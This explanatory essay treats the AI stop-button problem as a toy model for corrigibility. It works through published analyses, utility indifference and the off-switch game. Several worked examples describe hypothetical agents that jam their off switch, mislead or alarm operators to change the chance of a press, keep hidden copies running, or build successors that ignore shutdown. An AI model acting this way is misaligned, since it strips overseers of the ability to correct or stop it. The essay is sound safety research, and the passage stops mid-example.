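# The Stop-Button Problem as a Toy Model for Corrigibility

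## What is the stop-button problem?

The stop-button problem is the problem of designing an artificial agent that shuts down when its operators press a button and does not try to influence whether they press it. An agent here is any system that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a robot or a program. Its operators are the people entitled to correct or stop it. The popular name comes from Robert Miles's *AI "stop button" problem* (2017), a video on the YouTube channel Computerphile. Researchers had already been working on the problem for several years, and their papers mostly call it the shutdown problem.

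The idea of controlling a machine by cutting its power is even older. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a 1951 radio lecture in which Alan Turing imagined keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Turing did not ask what happens if the machine can foresee the shutdown and prevent it.

### A robot that fetches coffee

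Suppose a robot's only task is to bring a cup of coffee to a desk. Its designers have given it a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the robot prefers. Here the utility is 1 if the coffee reaches the desk and 0 if it does not. Suppose also that the robot is an expected-utility maximiser, which means it picks the action whose possible results have the highest average utility, with each result weighted by its probability.

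The robot has a stop button. It estimates a one in ten chance that somebody will press the button on the way, and it is otherwise certain to succeed. If it leaves the button alone, its expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. It could instead spend a minute jamming the button, with a one in a hundred chance that the café closes in the meantime. Jamming the button has an expected utility of 0.99, so the robot does it.

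The coffee robot avoids being switched off even though nothing in this sum refers to survival. A robot that is off delivers no coffee or, in a line that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Researchers call staying switched on an instrumental subgoal, because the robot pursues it only to help achieve something else. The example counters an argument, reported by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, that an AI would have no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody programmed a drive for self-preservation into it.

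In general, let *p* be the chance that the operators press the button, *V* the utility the agent expects if it carries on, *V*₀ the utility it expects if they stop it, and *c* the utility it loses by disabling the button. Disabling the button gives the agent higher expected utility when *p*(*V* − *V*₀) is greater than *c*. In this literature, an agent "has an incentive" to do something when doing it has higher expected utility than not doing it. The phrase implies nothing about feelings.

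By the same inequality, the agent has no reason to tamper if doing so takes too much effort or too many resources, or if a press is very unlikely. If *V*₀ is larger than *V*, the agent gains by getting itself switched off. Still, being off gets in the way of most goals that anyone would want to give a machine. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), the starting point for most later work, refers to "almost any utility function". In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) says only that many goals have this effect, which is a safer claim and still enough to make the problem serious.

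Similar reasoning applies to changes of goal. Suppose the operators decide they would rather have tea and set out to rewrite the robot's utility function. The robot's current function counts only coffee, so a future in which it fetches tea scores badly. Even if the robot knows that its operators meant it to fetch tea all along, it still maximises the coffee score. Soares and colleagues add that this knowledge could give it a reason to mislead the operators about what it is pursuing.

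All this is harmless in a machine that cannot interfere with its own shutdown. Thornley's example is MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. MuZero doesn't know that people could shut it down and couldn't stop them, so whether it shuts down depends (simplifying slightly) only on what people want. He contrasts it with an imaginary agent that knows about its off switch, has a goal, and can interfere with the switch. Whether that agent shuts down also depends on its own goal. An agent could interfere by making promises or threats, copying itself to other servers, or blocking access to its power source. Soares and colleagues likewise say that programming a simple agent to stop at the press of a button is easy, and that the difficulty begins once the agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider options such as disabling the shutdown code or talking its programmers out of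 pressing the button.

An expected-utility maximiser is an idealisation, and the argument requires only that the agent behave like one. A real machine need not contain a table of numbers that it consults. Thornley notes that readers who object to talk of artificial agents "knowing" and "wanting" can take him to mean that the agent acts as if it knew and wanted.

### What corrigibility requires

The stop button is one case of something wider. Soares and Fallenstein wrote their paper with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In their usage an AI system is corrigible if it goes along with whatever its creators see as a correction. The creators' judgement is the one that counts here, even where the agent's own utility function rates the correction as a mistake. A corrigible agent,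 in their definition, tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and at least these:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its operators' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures (a shutdown button, say) that break, or at least to notify the operators of the breakage.
4. It preserves the operators' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it builds new subsystems or modifies itself, and it creates new agents only if they are corrigible too.

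A corrigible coffee robot would help an engineer find a fault, rather than just stand still while the engineer opened its casing. If the wire behind the button worked loose, the robot would fix it or report it. If the robot wrote a program to order coffee online, its operators would have to be able to correct that program too, because otherwise the orders would continue after they stopped the robot.

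The words "at least" mean the list is a minimum. Corrigibility requires all four items, but an agent that meets them might still lack something nobody has thought to list.

Soares and colleagues reject the obvious way to make an agent behave like this, which is to subtract points from its utility for lying, blocking the button, and so on. An agent that gains by misleading its programmers, but loses points for whatever its utility function counts as deception, has a reason to search for ways of misleading them that fall outside that definition. Soares and colleagues think it is a mistake to build a system that runs this search, even if the search is likely to fail. They want an agent that never has an incentive to mislead or resist its programmers, so the requirements they then set for the button cover incentives as well as conduct.

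### What the button requires

As a first attempt, "Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) reduces the problem to an agent with a single shutdown button. This is a toy model, a deliberately simplified case that researchers study to learn about a more complicated one. Such models are common in the social sciences and decision theory. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their own off-switch game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player puzzle that represents many messier conflicts, and hope their game can likewise represent situations with many people, many machines, deception and physical coercion.

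In the version of Soares and colleagues the programmers start with two utility functions. One describes the agent's normal goal. It is a first stab at what the programmers want, possibly a flawed one, and the flaws are the reason for having a button at all. The other describes shutting down. The task is to combine the two into a single function that makes an agent behave well with regard to the button, and the authors say that it must meet at least five requirements:

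1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if the operators press the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent them from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself, or to cause anyone else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The third requirement is needed because an agent that is eager to be switched off can be unsafe. Operators press the button when something goes wrong, so an agent that gains from a press but cannot reach the button itself has a reason to make something go wrong.

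Without the fifth requirement, an agent that does nothing would trivially solve the problem. Thornley argues that, in practice, if the only agents that can be built to shut down reliably are useless, developers may well choose to build useful agents that do not shut down.

The first requirement assumes that shutting down can be defined. Soares and colleagues assume a utility function for this and call that assumption unrealistic. In *Shutdown problem* (2016), Yudkowsky divides the work into finding a function that really means "suspend yourself safely to disk" and building an agent that switches to that function when a button is pressed, without trying to cause or prevent the press. As an example of the first part going wrong, he describes an agent that suspends itself but leaves a hidden copy running to carry out the old goal. Shutting down is easy to define for the coffee robot, but it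 is much less clear what stopping safely would involve for an agent halfway through putting up a building, with heavy machinery in motion.

### The two lists side by side

| Corrigibility | The stop button | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerate, preferably assist, attempts to alter the agent or turn it off | Shut down at the press of the button | Altering the agent drops out, and so does assistance |
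| Do not manipulate or deceive the operators | No incentive to prevent or to cause a press | Only influence over a single event remains |
| Repair broken safety measures or report them | No counterpart | The whole item drops out |
| Preserve the operators' ability to correct or shut down, in new agents too | Build successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands | Obeying shutdown replaces openness to correction in general |
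| No counterpart | Otherwise pursue the normal goal | New: the agent must also be useful |

The largest loss, in the first row, is that the five requirements cover only stopping. They don't help operators who want the robot to make tea instead of coffee and to keep running while they make the change. Thornley gives a partial answer in a footnote. If people can shut down the agents that serve their old wishes, they can create new agents to serve the new ones. This replaces the agent instead of correcting it, which works where stopping does little harm and starting again is easy. It works less well for operators who want to keep most of what an agent has learned and change one thing.

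The missing repair clause is a less serious problem, but not a trivial one. The second requirement rules out a robot that has a reason to cut the wire to its own button, but it doesn't require the robot to report that the wire has worn through.

The shorter list is more demanding than the definition of corrigibility in two ways. It requires that the agent have no incentive to interfere with the button, while the definition requires only that the agent not attempt to manipulate anyone. A robot that would gain from jamming the button but never tries to therefore fails the second requirement. The shorter list also requires the agent to be useful, which is what makes the problem hard. Many designs would produce an agent that never resists its operators if it didn't also have to fetch the coffee.

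Some later authors have shortened the list further. Thornley's shutdown problem requires only that the agent shut down when someone presses the button, not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue goals competently. He notes that corrigibility, as he reads it, also requires the agent to repair the button, let people modify its architecture, and keep doing both as it creates subagents and modifies itself.

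*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, a January 2026 workshop paper by the computer scientist Aran Nayebi, paraphrases the five button requirements and labels them the definition of corrigibility. The 2015 wording partly invites this, since Soares and colleagues introduce the five as what a "corrigible utility function solving the shutdown problem" must satisfy. Nayebi's design goes beyond the button by also rewarding the agent for telling the truth, which is closer to the second item of the original definition than any of the five requirements is. But his paper claims a "complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game", and he judges its completeness by the criteria of the button problem.

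The word "corrigibility" now covers both lists, so proofs about the shorter one can be mistaken for proofs about both. Soares and colleagues studied the button to better understand corrigibility as a whole, and they said twice that they did not expect anyone to use their techniques to fit real agents with shutdown buttons. How much can studying the shorter list teach us about the longer one?

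## Why study corrigibility through a single button?

Researchers who think the stop button is the right place to start have given five main reasons. None of them depends on anyone ever fitting a real machine with such a button.

### The case for starting small

The button problem is small enough to write down in full. In the model that Soares and colleagues used, the agent acts once, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then acts again. Suppose the coffee robot can first either set off for the café or jam the button, and can then either deliver coffee or shut down. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible histories, so a utility function for this robot is a list of eight numbers. Two more numbers give the chance of a press after each opening move. From these ten numbers, anyone can work out by hand what the robot will do, by finding the better final action for each opening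 move and observation, then picking the opening move with the higher expected utility.

Most of the properties on the longer list can't be formalised this way. To formalise "does not deceive its operators", a researcher needs a formula that separates deception from everything else, and Thornley doubts that a simple formula exists even for identifying manipulation of a button. Soares and colleagues would ideally want a system that understands it may be flawed, but they wrote that they were "not even close" to formalising one.

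Soares and colleagues think the stop button is the right small problem to study because it shows the difficulties of corrigibility "in miniature". Shutting a system down is a crude way of correcting it, and the coffee robot resists shutdown for the same reason that it resists a change of goal, since either would mean less coffee. A method that removes the reason in one case might therefore remove it in the other. But they thought it quite likely that researchers would end up describing corrigible reasoning in a framework that looks nothing like theirs, which combines two utility functions. They hoped that an understanding of the incentives would still carry over.

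The five requirements also make it possible to say exactly where a proposal fails. Soares and colleagues could say that their own best design failed the fourth, because it gave the agent no reason to build successors that obey shutdown commands. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which proposes a way to turn any goal into one that accepts correction, claims to meet the first three requirements and the last, and offers an extension for the fourth. A reader can dispute each of these claims separately, which would be much harder if the paper claimed only that the agent is "cooperative".

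Checking a design still takes some judgment, because the fourth and fifth requirements conflict. A robot that spends an hour making sure its coffee-ordering program stops on command is an hour late with the coffee. Soares and colleagues could not say how much delay is right, but they saw that an agent should not be told to preserve its shutdown behavior "at all costs", because it might spend its resources repeatedly verifying that it could still shut down.

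A puzzle with fixed rules is open to people who have never trained a neural network. Thornley addresses his paper to decision theorists, who mostly study how people choose or how rational people would choose. He proposes that they give more attention to a third branch, "constructive decision theory", which asks how we want artificial agents to choose and how to create agents that do. He expects a solution to the shutdown problem to consist of conditions on an agent's preferences, a proof that agents meeting them can be shut down, and a training method that produces such agents. Philosophers have practice with conditions and proofs, and could work with engineers on the training.

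The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the 2015 paper began, had already tried to recruit outsiders this way, with mixed results. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online supplement to MIRI's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the attempt. MIRI ran workshops with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, but nobody came up with a really good idea. Grant-makers and journal editors were hard to reach. A surprising number of people saw a simple mathematical puzzle and concluded that MIRI expected AI to be simple and mathematical. Philosophers have been more receptive. *Philosophical Studies* published Thornley's paper, and others have since taken up the problem. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), for example, disputes how hard it is.

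The remaining reason to study a single button is that it can also model changing an agent's goals. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, a page on a reference site that covered AI alignment, describes a "switch problem" in which an agent must change from one utility function to another when a button is pressed. This is the second half of Yudkowsky's division of the shutdown problem, with the added condition that the agent must want to keep the button working even if it can rewrite its own code. The new function could describe shutting down or fetching tea. The switch problem therefore includes altering the agent, which was left out when corrigibility was reduced to the five requirements.

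On this reading, the operators press the button to answer one yes-or-no question about what they want, and the agent has to incorporate the answer into its goals. The button is therefore the smallest case of value learning, in which a machine learns from people what to pursue. One answer picks between two goals, and twenty answers could pick among more than a million. MIRI also reads the problem this way and now wishes it had chosen a name like "the preference-learning problem".

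MIRI lists several ways for such a learner to go wrong. It might remove the mechanism that adjusts its goals, or manipulate people into giving answers that are easy to satisfy. The button model has a counterpart for each: a robot that deletes its shutdown code, and a robot that frightens its operators into pressing the button. MIRI also worries about a learner that works out in advance where all its learning will lead, acts on the result, and ignores people trying to tell it that the learning went wrong. A single press leaves little room for that failure, which arises only when people want to correct how the agent responds to correction. Even so, this is probably the best of the five reasons, because it connects the button to something developers would have to get right even if they didn't care about off switches.

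### Smooth slopes and crowded cities

MIRI defends the puzzle's use of utility functions as a simplification like those in introductory physics. Students first model a perfect sphere on a perfectly smooth slope with no air resistance, and a student who can't do that will have even more trouble with realistic problems. MIRI grants that real AI systems are messier, with preferences that nobody asked for.

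MIRI also argues that if there were a "natural shape" for an AI that lets people fix their mistakes, a simple mathematical version of it should appear in simple models. A natural shape here means a way of being correctable that fits with the rest of the agent's planning and needs no special patch. Researchers have instead found a series of patches, each of which fails in some other way. MIRI takes this as a sign that openness to correction conflicts with the structure of planning in general, and that real systems will show the same difficulty.

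Knowing the shape would help even developers who train their systems instead of writing them line by line. MIRI compares these developers to someone choosing examples to teach a machine addition. A person who understands addition can choose good examples and test whether the machine has learned the general rule, but a person who knows only that 2 + 7 = 9 and 12 + 4 = 16 will struggle to do either.

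The failure so far to find a simple formal description of corrigibility gives some reason for pessimism, but less than it seems to. MIRI says that nobody has worked on the problem remotely as hard as physicists have worked on string theory. Most of the search has also been limited to agents that maximise expected utility, and a property that is awkward to express in one framework can be simple in another.

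Philosophers of science have asked when toy models, like those in physics, can teach us about the real thing. Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, sort these models by whether they are based on a well-confirmed theory. One of their examples is a model of the solar system with only the Sun and one planet. An astronomer can use Newtonian mechanics to add the other planets and the moons and work out how the orbit will change. The paper calls such a model "embedded", and the smooth slope is embedded too. Verreault-Julien (2023), in *Toy models, dispositions, and the power to explain*, gives the similar example of falling bodies. The rate at which things fall without air resistance is informative even about a feather, because physicists know how gravity and air resistance combine.

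Other toy models are not based on a well-confirmed theory, and Reutlinger and colleagues call these "autonomous". Their main example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of agent are scattered at random over a grid, and an agent moves when fewer than about 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. After a few rounds the grid separates into blocks. The model leaves out income and education, which affect segregation in Chicago, and sociologists have no well-confirmed theory of how to add them.

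The stop button looks more like Schelling's grid than like the smooth slope. It draws on the extensive mathematics of expected-utility theory, but that doesn't make the model itself well confirmed. Reutlinger and colleagues illustrate this with a model that treats people trading money as colliding gas molecules. The physics is well confirmed for gases, which doesn't make it well confirmed for trade. Similarly, nobody has established that advanced AI systems behave as expected-utility maximisers, and Thorstad notes that some philosophers dispute it. There is also no law for predicting how the button problem changes when one adds a persuadable operator or a half-learned goal. MIRI's comparison therefore makes the button model seem somewhat better supported than it is.

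A model that stands alone can still be useful. Schelling's grid shows that segregation can arise among people with only mild preferences about their neighbours, which refutes the claim that it must come from strong prejudice. Reutlinger and colleagues call this "how-possibly" understanding. The coffee robot also refutes a claim, that a machine needs a drive for self-preservation to resist being switched off. A model of this kind can also lead to better ones. In the trading model, agents who meet pool all their money and split it at random. A later version that lets them hold back some savings matches real income data more closely.

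Nguyen (2019), in *It's not a game*, argues that a highly simplified model can be accurate if people interpret it properly. As Verreault-Julien explains, Nguyen reads Schelling's model as a claim that cities whose residents have weak preferences for similar neighbors are susceptible to segregation. A city may be susceptible even if other forces prevent segregation. Verreault-Julien accepts this, but says that a susceptibility that never shows itself doesn't explain what actually happens.

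On Nguyen's reading, the button model represents agents of a certain kind as susceptible to resisting shutdown. A system can have this weakness and still never resist, because something else in it always outweighs the incentive. Engineers would want to know about the weakness and also how strong the opposing factor is, which they can't learn from the model.

### When nothing works in the simple case

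Arguments about the button often conflate two inferences. The first is that if no design works in the simple case, harder cases will be no easier. The second is that if a design works in the simple case, it will work in general. The first is sometimes sound, but the second almost never is, so they need separate tests.

MIRI infers from failure on the toy problem to failure in the real world when it says that "all the extra complications in the real world don't make the problem easier". One version of this inference holds. If an agent is supposed to be correctable in every situation, those situations include a bare room with a button and nothing to learn from the person who presses it. A proof that no agent can behave well in that room therefore also proves that no agent can behave well in every situation.

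Often, though, researchers have only searched for a solution and failed to find one. MIRI's workshops did not prove that a good solution was impossible. Where proofs exist, they cover particular kinds of agent. Nayebi, for example, proves that no agent maximising a single stream of reward can meet all five requirements across a broad class of environments. He then proposes an agent with several separate rewards in a strict order of priority, with safety ranked above the task. His proof doesn't rule out this design, because it applies only to agents with one reward.

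The simple case may also leave out something that would have helped. In MIRI's example, a sphere released on a perfectly smooth slope slides without rolling, because it needs friction to turn. Someone who studied only smooth slopes might conclude that rolling is impossible and that adding friction could only make matters worse.

The button model may be too simple because it leaves out what the operators know. The robot in the opening example was certain that coffee was worth 1, so it could learn nothing from a press about what was worth doing. The off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues removes that certainty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its owner wants coffee, in which case delivering it is worth 1, and a 40% chance that she is trying to sleep, in which case it is worth −1. The robot tries to do whatever is worth most to her.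 If it jams the button and goes ahead, it expects 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it leaves the button alone, and she presses it exactly when she doesn't want coffee, it expects 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. The robot now has a reason to keep the button working, because her decision gives it information it lacks.

An added complication can therefore make the problem easier, but only under certain conditions. If the owner makes the wrong call a fraction *e* of the time, leaving the button alone is worth 0.6 − *e*, and the robot does better to jam it when *e* is above 0.4. *The Veto Variable* (2026) highlights another limit, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out themselves. An agent that can get the same information elsewhere may prefer to disable the switch, get that information, and then decide.

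The result also assumes an agent that already aims at what its owner wants. *Corrigibility Transformation* stresses that building such an agent is itself a difficult open problem. Soares and colleagues made a related objection in 2015, with a deliberately crude example. Programmers tell an agent to maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans, and assume that if it does something alarming they can simply tell it that they are dissatisfied. The agent is uncertain and does learn from people, but it is uncertain about the wrong thing. It learns whether opiates or stimulants satisfy them more, and it resists anyone who tries to switch it off to stop it drugging them. Adding an informative operator moves much of the difficulty from the button to how the agent interprets its operators, which may be an easier or a harder problem.

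Thorstad argues that simple arguments for shutdown resistance also leave out detail about the agent's goals. They give the agent one goal, whereas a real agent might have many, and some of them, such as respect for what people want, could count against resisting. He is mainly interested in shutdowns that would prevent an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. A catastrophe would frustrate many goals, so an agent that foresaw causing one might have less reason to resist shutdown than the coffee robot has. Thorstad doesn't conclude that such agents would be easy to shut down, only that the argument for difficulty needs further premises about the agent's goals and how much weight each one has. He also observes that researchers have used formal models to argue both that shutdown is difficult and that it is not. Much of the disagreement must therefore be about what to put in the model.

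### When something works in the simple case

A general solution to corrigibility has to work everywhere, so failing on the button problem can rule it out, although succeeding there shows very little. The literature on the problem has good examples of designs that work until someone adds a detail.

The obvious repair to the coffee robot is to give it 1 point for shutting down when someone presses the button, the same as for delivering coffee. If there is a 10% chance that someone presses the button, the robot expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1 point if it leaves the button alone and 0.99 if it spends a minute jamming it, so it leaves the button alone. Soares and colleagues found that equal payoffs do remove the incentive to interfere in a model where the agent observes only whether someone has pressed the button. But if the robot hears on the way that the café has probably closed, its chance of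 delivering coffee falls to, say, 30%, while shutting down is still worth a full point, so it presses its own button. MIRI describes the same failure, in which balancing the payoffs can work for a moment but any setback upsets the balance. More careful versions keep adjusting the payoffs, but these also failed when Soares and colleagues let the agent build successors or watch a coin toss.

A design can also pass because the agent doesn't understand that it can be interrupted. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied whether learning programs would learn to avoid interruption. Q-learners, which learn by trial and error how good each action is in each situation, did not. Arbital explains that a Q-learner values every situation as if it will always go on to take the best available action, so its estimates ignore the possibility of interruption. This good result depends on the agent not knowing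 that people can interrupt it, which a system capable enough to be worth worrying about would presumably know. The agents in the study also could not modify themselves.

Thornley finds the same gap in training. Suppose engineers penalise a robot each time it blocks someone's way to the button, until it stops. The robot may have learned to leave the button alone in general, or only to stay out of people's way. If it learned only the latter, it would pass every test of blocking but might still install a decoy button or persuade another machine to do the blocking. Even a general aversion to interfering with the button might be too weak to stop the robot when it has an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goals.

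Solving the simple case would still be useful, if only to show that the five requirements don't contradict one another in that case, just as Schelling's grid showed that segregation doesn't need strong prejudice. In 2015, Soares and colleagues reported only partial solutions, which did not meet all five requirements.

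## What did the first analysis of the button find?

Soares and colleagues worked out their partial solutions in the small model described above. In six short theorems, they showed that an obvious design fails and that a cleverer one fixes that fault but has a serious fault of its own.

### Joining two goals

The agent picks its first action, *a*₁, from a finite list. It then makes an observation, *o*, which always reveals whether the programmers have pressed the button and may reveal other things. It responds with a final action, *a*₂. The agent has a probability for each possible observation given each first action, so it can calculate how its first action affects the chance of a press. A single function, *U*(*a*₁, *o*, *a*₂), scores the whole history.

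The agent chooses as the coffee robot did. It finds its best last action for every case, then picks the first action with the highest expected score. Getting it to obey the button at the last step is easy. Any interference happens at the first step, when the agent can foresee the press and still has time to influence it.

The programmers start with the normal utility function, *U*ₙ, and the shutdown utility function, *U*ₛ. The simplest way to combine them is to use *U*ₙ for histories without a button press and *U*ₛ for histories with one. In the first version of the model, *U*ₛ has only two values: a higher number, here called *c*, if the agent's last action is a shutdown, and a lower number otherwise.

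A utility function on its own has no fixed scale. Adding 100 to all its numbers, or doubling them, doesn't change the agent's choices. Any *c* that is the higher of the two makes the agent shut down after a press, but the size of *c* matters at the first step. There the agent compares a future in which it shuts down with one in which it finishes its job, and the scores for those futures come from two functions that nobody has put on a common scale.

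### What a shutdown should be worth

Suppose the agent's default opening move leads to an outcome worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and there is a 50% chance that somebody will. The agent has two other moves. It can mislead the programmers about how the work is going, which cuts the chance of a press to 10%, or it can alarm them, which raises the chance to 90%. Either move wastes time, so the outcome without a press is then worth only 9. The expected utilities are:

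- default: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × *c* = 5 + 0.5*c*
- mislead: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × *c* = 8.1 + 0.1*c*
- alarm: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × *c* = 0.9 + 0.9*c*

The agent misleads the programmers when *c* is below 7.75, alarms them when *c* is above 10.25, and leaves the button alone in between.

Theorem 1 generalizes the lower limit. If the agent has a costly way to make a press less likely, it prefers using it to the default when *c* is below some level. Theorem 2 gives the matching upper limit, above which the agent prefers a costly way to make a press more likely. The limits depend on what the agent can do, so the programmers can't know them in advance.

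The safe range is lopsided because the agent incurs the loss from interfering only if nobody presses the button, so an agent that provokes a press will probably avoid the loss, while one that makes a press unlikely probably won't. In this example, setting *c* a little too high is therefore more dangerous than setting it too low by the same amount.

The range also narrows as interference gets cheaper:

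| Utility lost by interfering | Safe values of *c* |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.75 to 10.25 |
| 0.1 | 9.775 to 10.025 |
| 0.01 | 9.9775 to 10.0025 |
| 0 | 10 only |

A rough guess at *c* is good enough if the agent finds it hard to influence its programmers. But if it can influence them with almost no effort, *c* has to be almost exactly 10, the most the agent can get when nobody presses the button. Soares and colleagues recommend setting *c* to 10 in this version of the model.

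The same results apply beyond machines and off switches. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an online walkthrough of the 2015 paper, illustrates them with a casino example. A gambler has a 50% chance of winning $100 and otherwise gets $10, an average of $55. She should accept an offer to cut the larger prize to $90 and raise its chance to 75%, because the gamble is then worth $70. If both prizes are $100, she has no reason to pay for better odds. Anyone who maximises expected value will pay something for better odds when the prizes are unequal, and Theorems 1 and 2 apply this to a button.

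The harder problem is that the right value of *c* changes. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent might start out balanced and then win the lottery, which would give it much more to lose from a shutdown. The coffee robot instead had less to lose once it heard that the café had probably closed.

### Making the agent indifferent

Stuart Armstrong had already suggested a way to make the balance adjust itself. His *Utility indifference* (2010), a technical report that shares its title with the later Arbital page, describes an AI whose motives its makers don't fully understand, and a person in a room with a finger on a detonator. A capable AI would gain control of the detonator, or of the person, before it did anything suspicious. If it valued being blown up exactly as much as getting away with its plan, it would have no reason to do this, and ignoring the detonator would make its plan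 simpler and less likely to go wrong. But the AI's makers can't set that value by hand, because they don't know how much the AI stands to gain by defecting. If they did, they could make defection worthless instead.

Armstrong's solution, in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), was to calculate the adjustment from the AI's own utility function, whatever that turns out to be. In his example, a button sends a shutdown signal along a wire, where a random event lets the signal through or, very rarely, blocks it. The programmers shift the AI's utility in the worlds where the signal gets through, so that on average it equals the utility in the worlds where the signal is blocked.

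He had considered a more direct method, making the AI believe that nobody would ever press the button. He rejected it because "the button will never be pressed" is hard to define in basic terms, and he thought it dangerous to give false beliefs to a potential superintelligence. Changing what the AI values avoids both problems.

Soares and colleagues dropped the wire and applied a similar adjustment to the press itself. After a press, their agent receives *U*ₛ plus an extra amount that depends on its first action:

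*f*(*a*₁) = E[*U*ₙ | no press; *a*₁] − E[*U*ₛ | press; *a*₁]

Here E[*U*ₙ | no press; *a*₁] is the normal utility the agent expects if it takes action *a*₁ and nobody presses the button, and the other term is the shutdown utility it expects if somebody does. After a press, subtracting the shutdown utility and adding the normal utility leaves the agent with the same expected utility as if nobody had pressed the button, so it has no reason to seek or avoid a press.

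Suppose that *U*ₛ gives 3 for shutting down. With the default move from the earlier example, the agent gets 10 if nobody presses the button and 3 − 3 + 10 = 10 if somebody does. With either of the interfering moves, it gets 9 in both cases. The default therefore has the higher expected utility, regardless of how each move affects the chance of a press.

By Theorem 3, the agent still acts on *U*ₛ once it observes a press. The adjustment depends only on the first action, so at the last step it adds the same amount to every option and can't change which is best. By Theorem 4, the agent compares first actions only by the normal utility it expects if nobody presses the button, so it will not give up any of that utility merely to change the chance of a press. By Theorem 5, its first action is therefore the one an ordinary *U*ₙ-maximiser would take if it were certain that nobody would press the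 button.

So the agent chooses its first action as if it believed the button would not be pressed, which is the false belief Armstrong had declined to give it. Its beliefs are still correct, and it recognises a press and obeys. But it gives no weight to a press beforehand, because it values each outcome with a press the same as carrying on.

The same method works for changes of goal. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) illustrates this with a robot at a concert. The robot first works at the door, giving wristbands to people who are old enough to drink, while humans check 1% of its decisions and penalise mistakes. Later it works at the bar, where it earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. If the robot counts both rewards from the start, it gives everybody a wristband, because this earns it an average of 0.99 points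 per customer, compared with about 0.50 for doing the first job properly. Armstrong and O'Rourke add a correction when the robot changes jobs. The correction gives the robot what it could still have earned under the old reward and subtracts what it expects to earn at the bar. The robot then gains nothing from handing out extra wristbands, so it gives them only to people who look old enough.

### Successors that ignore the button

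An agent that is indifferent to whether its button is pressed is also indifferent to what happens after the press. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is starting a construction project and has to write the software for the heavy machinery. It could write software that safely stops the machines when somebody presses the button, or software that ignores the button and is very slightly quicker to write. The table gives invented numbers for the two options.

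| | Software that obeys | Software that ignores the button |
|---|---|---|
| Normal utility if nobody presses | 9.99 | 10 |
| Shutdown utility if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000,000 |
| Adjustment | 9.99 | 1,000,010 |
| Total if somebody presses | 9.99 | 10 |

The agent writes the software that ignores the button. The shutdown function assigns the result a catastrophically low utility, but the adjustment cancels the whole penalty. Theorem 6 generalises this: an indifferent agent accepts any loss of shutdown utility, however large, for any gain in normal utility, however small. It would do the same when changing its own code. The agent therefore completely fails the fourth requirement, that it build successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.

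Arbital attributes the problem to the subtraction and gives a rule of thumb: "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". With the minus sign, anything that makes a shutdown go worse also raises the agent's compensation for it.

The problem extends beyond successors. In an example from *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an AI coordinates a fleet of drones, and its programmers want it to land them before it shuts down. Their shutdown function gives a careful landing a much higher score than letting the drones fall. By Theorem 3, the agent will land them if it still can when the button is pressed, but it will not have used any fuel, time or other resources beforehand to make sure that it can.

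An indifferent agent leaves its button alone only because the button is irrelevant to its plans, and it would discard the button just as readily. This is easy to miss, because an agent with nothing to gain from interfering with its button sounds like one that respects it. Armstrong acknowledged part of this in 2015, when he wrote that such an AI might dismantle the button if it needed the raw materials. He thought indifference would have to be combined with "more active measures". In his 2010 report, he had already warned that "great care" would be necessary with an AI that improves itself, though he expected the AI to carry the adjustment over to its new utility function.

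It is less clear whether Armstrong's version, with the random event on the wire, escapes the problem. Soares and colleagues write that it avoids "this particular failure mode". But Armstrong, a co-author of that paper, lists the problem in a footnote to his own paper as an issue for the indifference approach, and suggests that a small tweak might resolve it. He seems right that it is an issue. His formula contains the same subtraction, and he proves that an agent about to switch to a new goal doesn't care about actions that affect only how well it will later achieve that goal. Such an agent has no reason to look after its shutdown behaviour. Armstrong presents this lack of concern for future goals as "a feature of the setup, not a bug", because indifference requires it.

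*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a different version with a similar flaw. The agent's reward for shutting down equals the reward it would expect once it has reached the point where somebody can press the button. The agent may still have an incentive to avoid reaching that point, or to turn itself into an agent without a button. In one of the paper's cases, avoiding the button slightly reduces the agent's reward, and the agent lets people shut it down. The paper calls the scheme brittle because small changes to the set-up can reverse this result, and suggests basing the reward for shutting down on what the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown.

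### Rigging a coin toss

The other failure appears when the agent observes something besides the button. Suppose it also sees the result of a coin toss, worth 10 under *U*ₙ if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can only watch, or it can build a tiny arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

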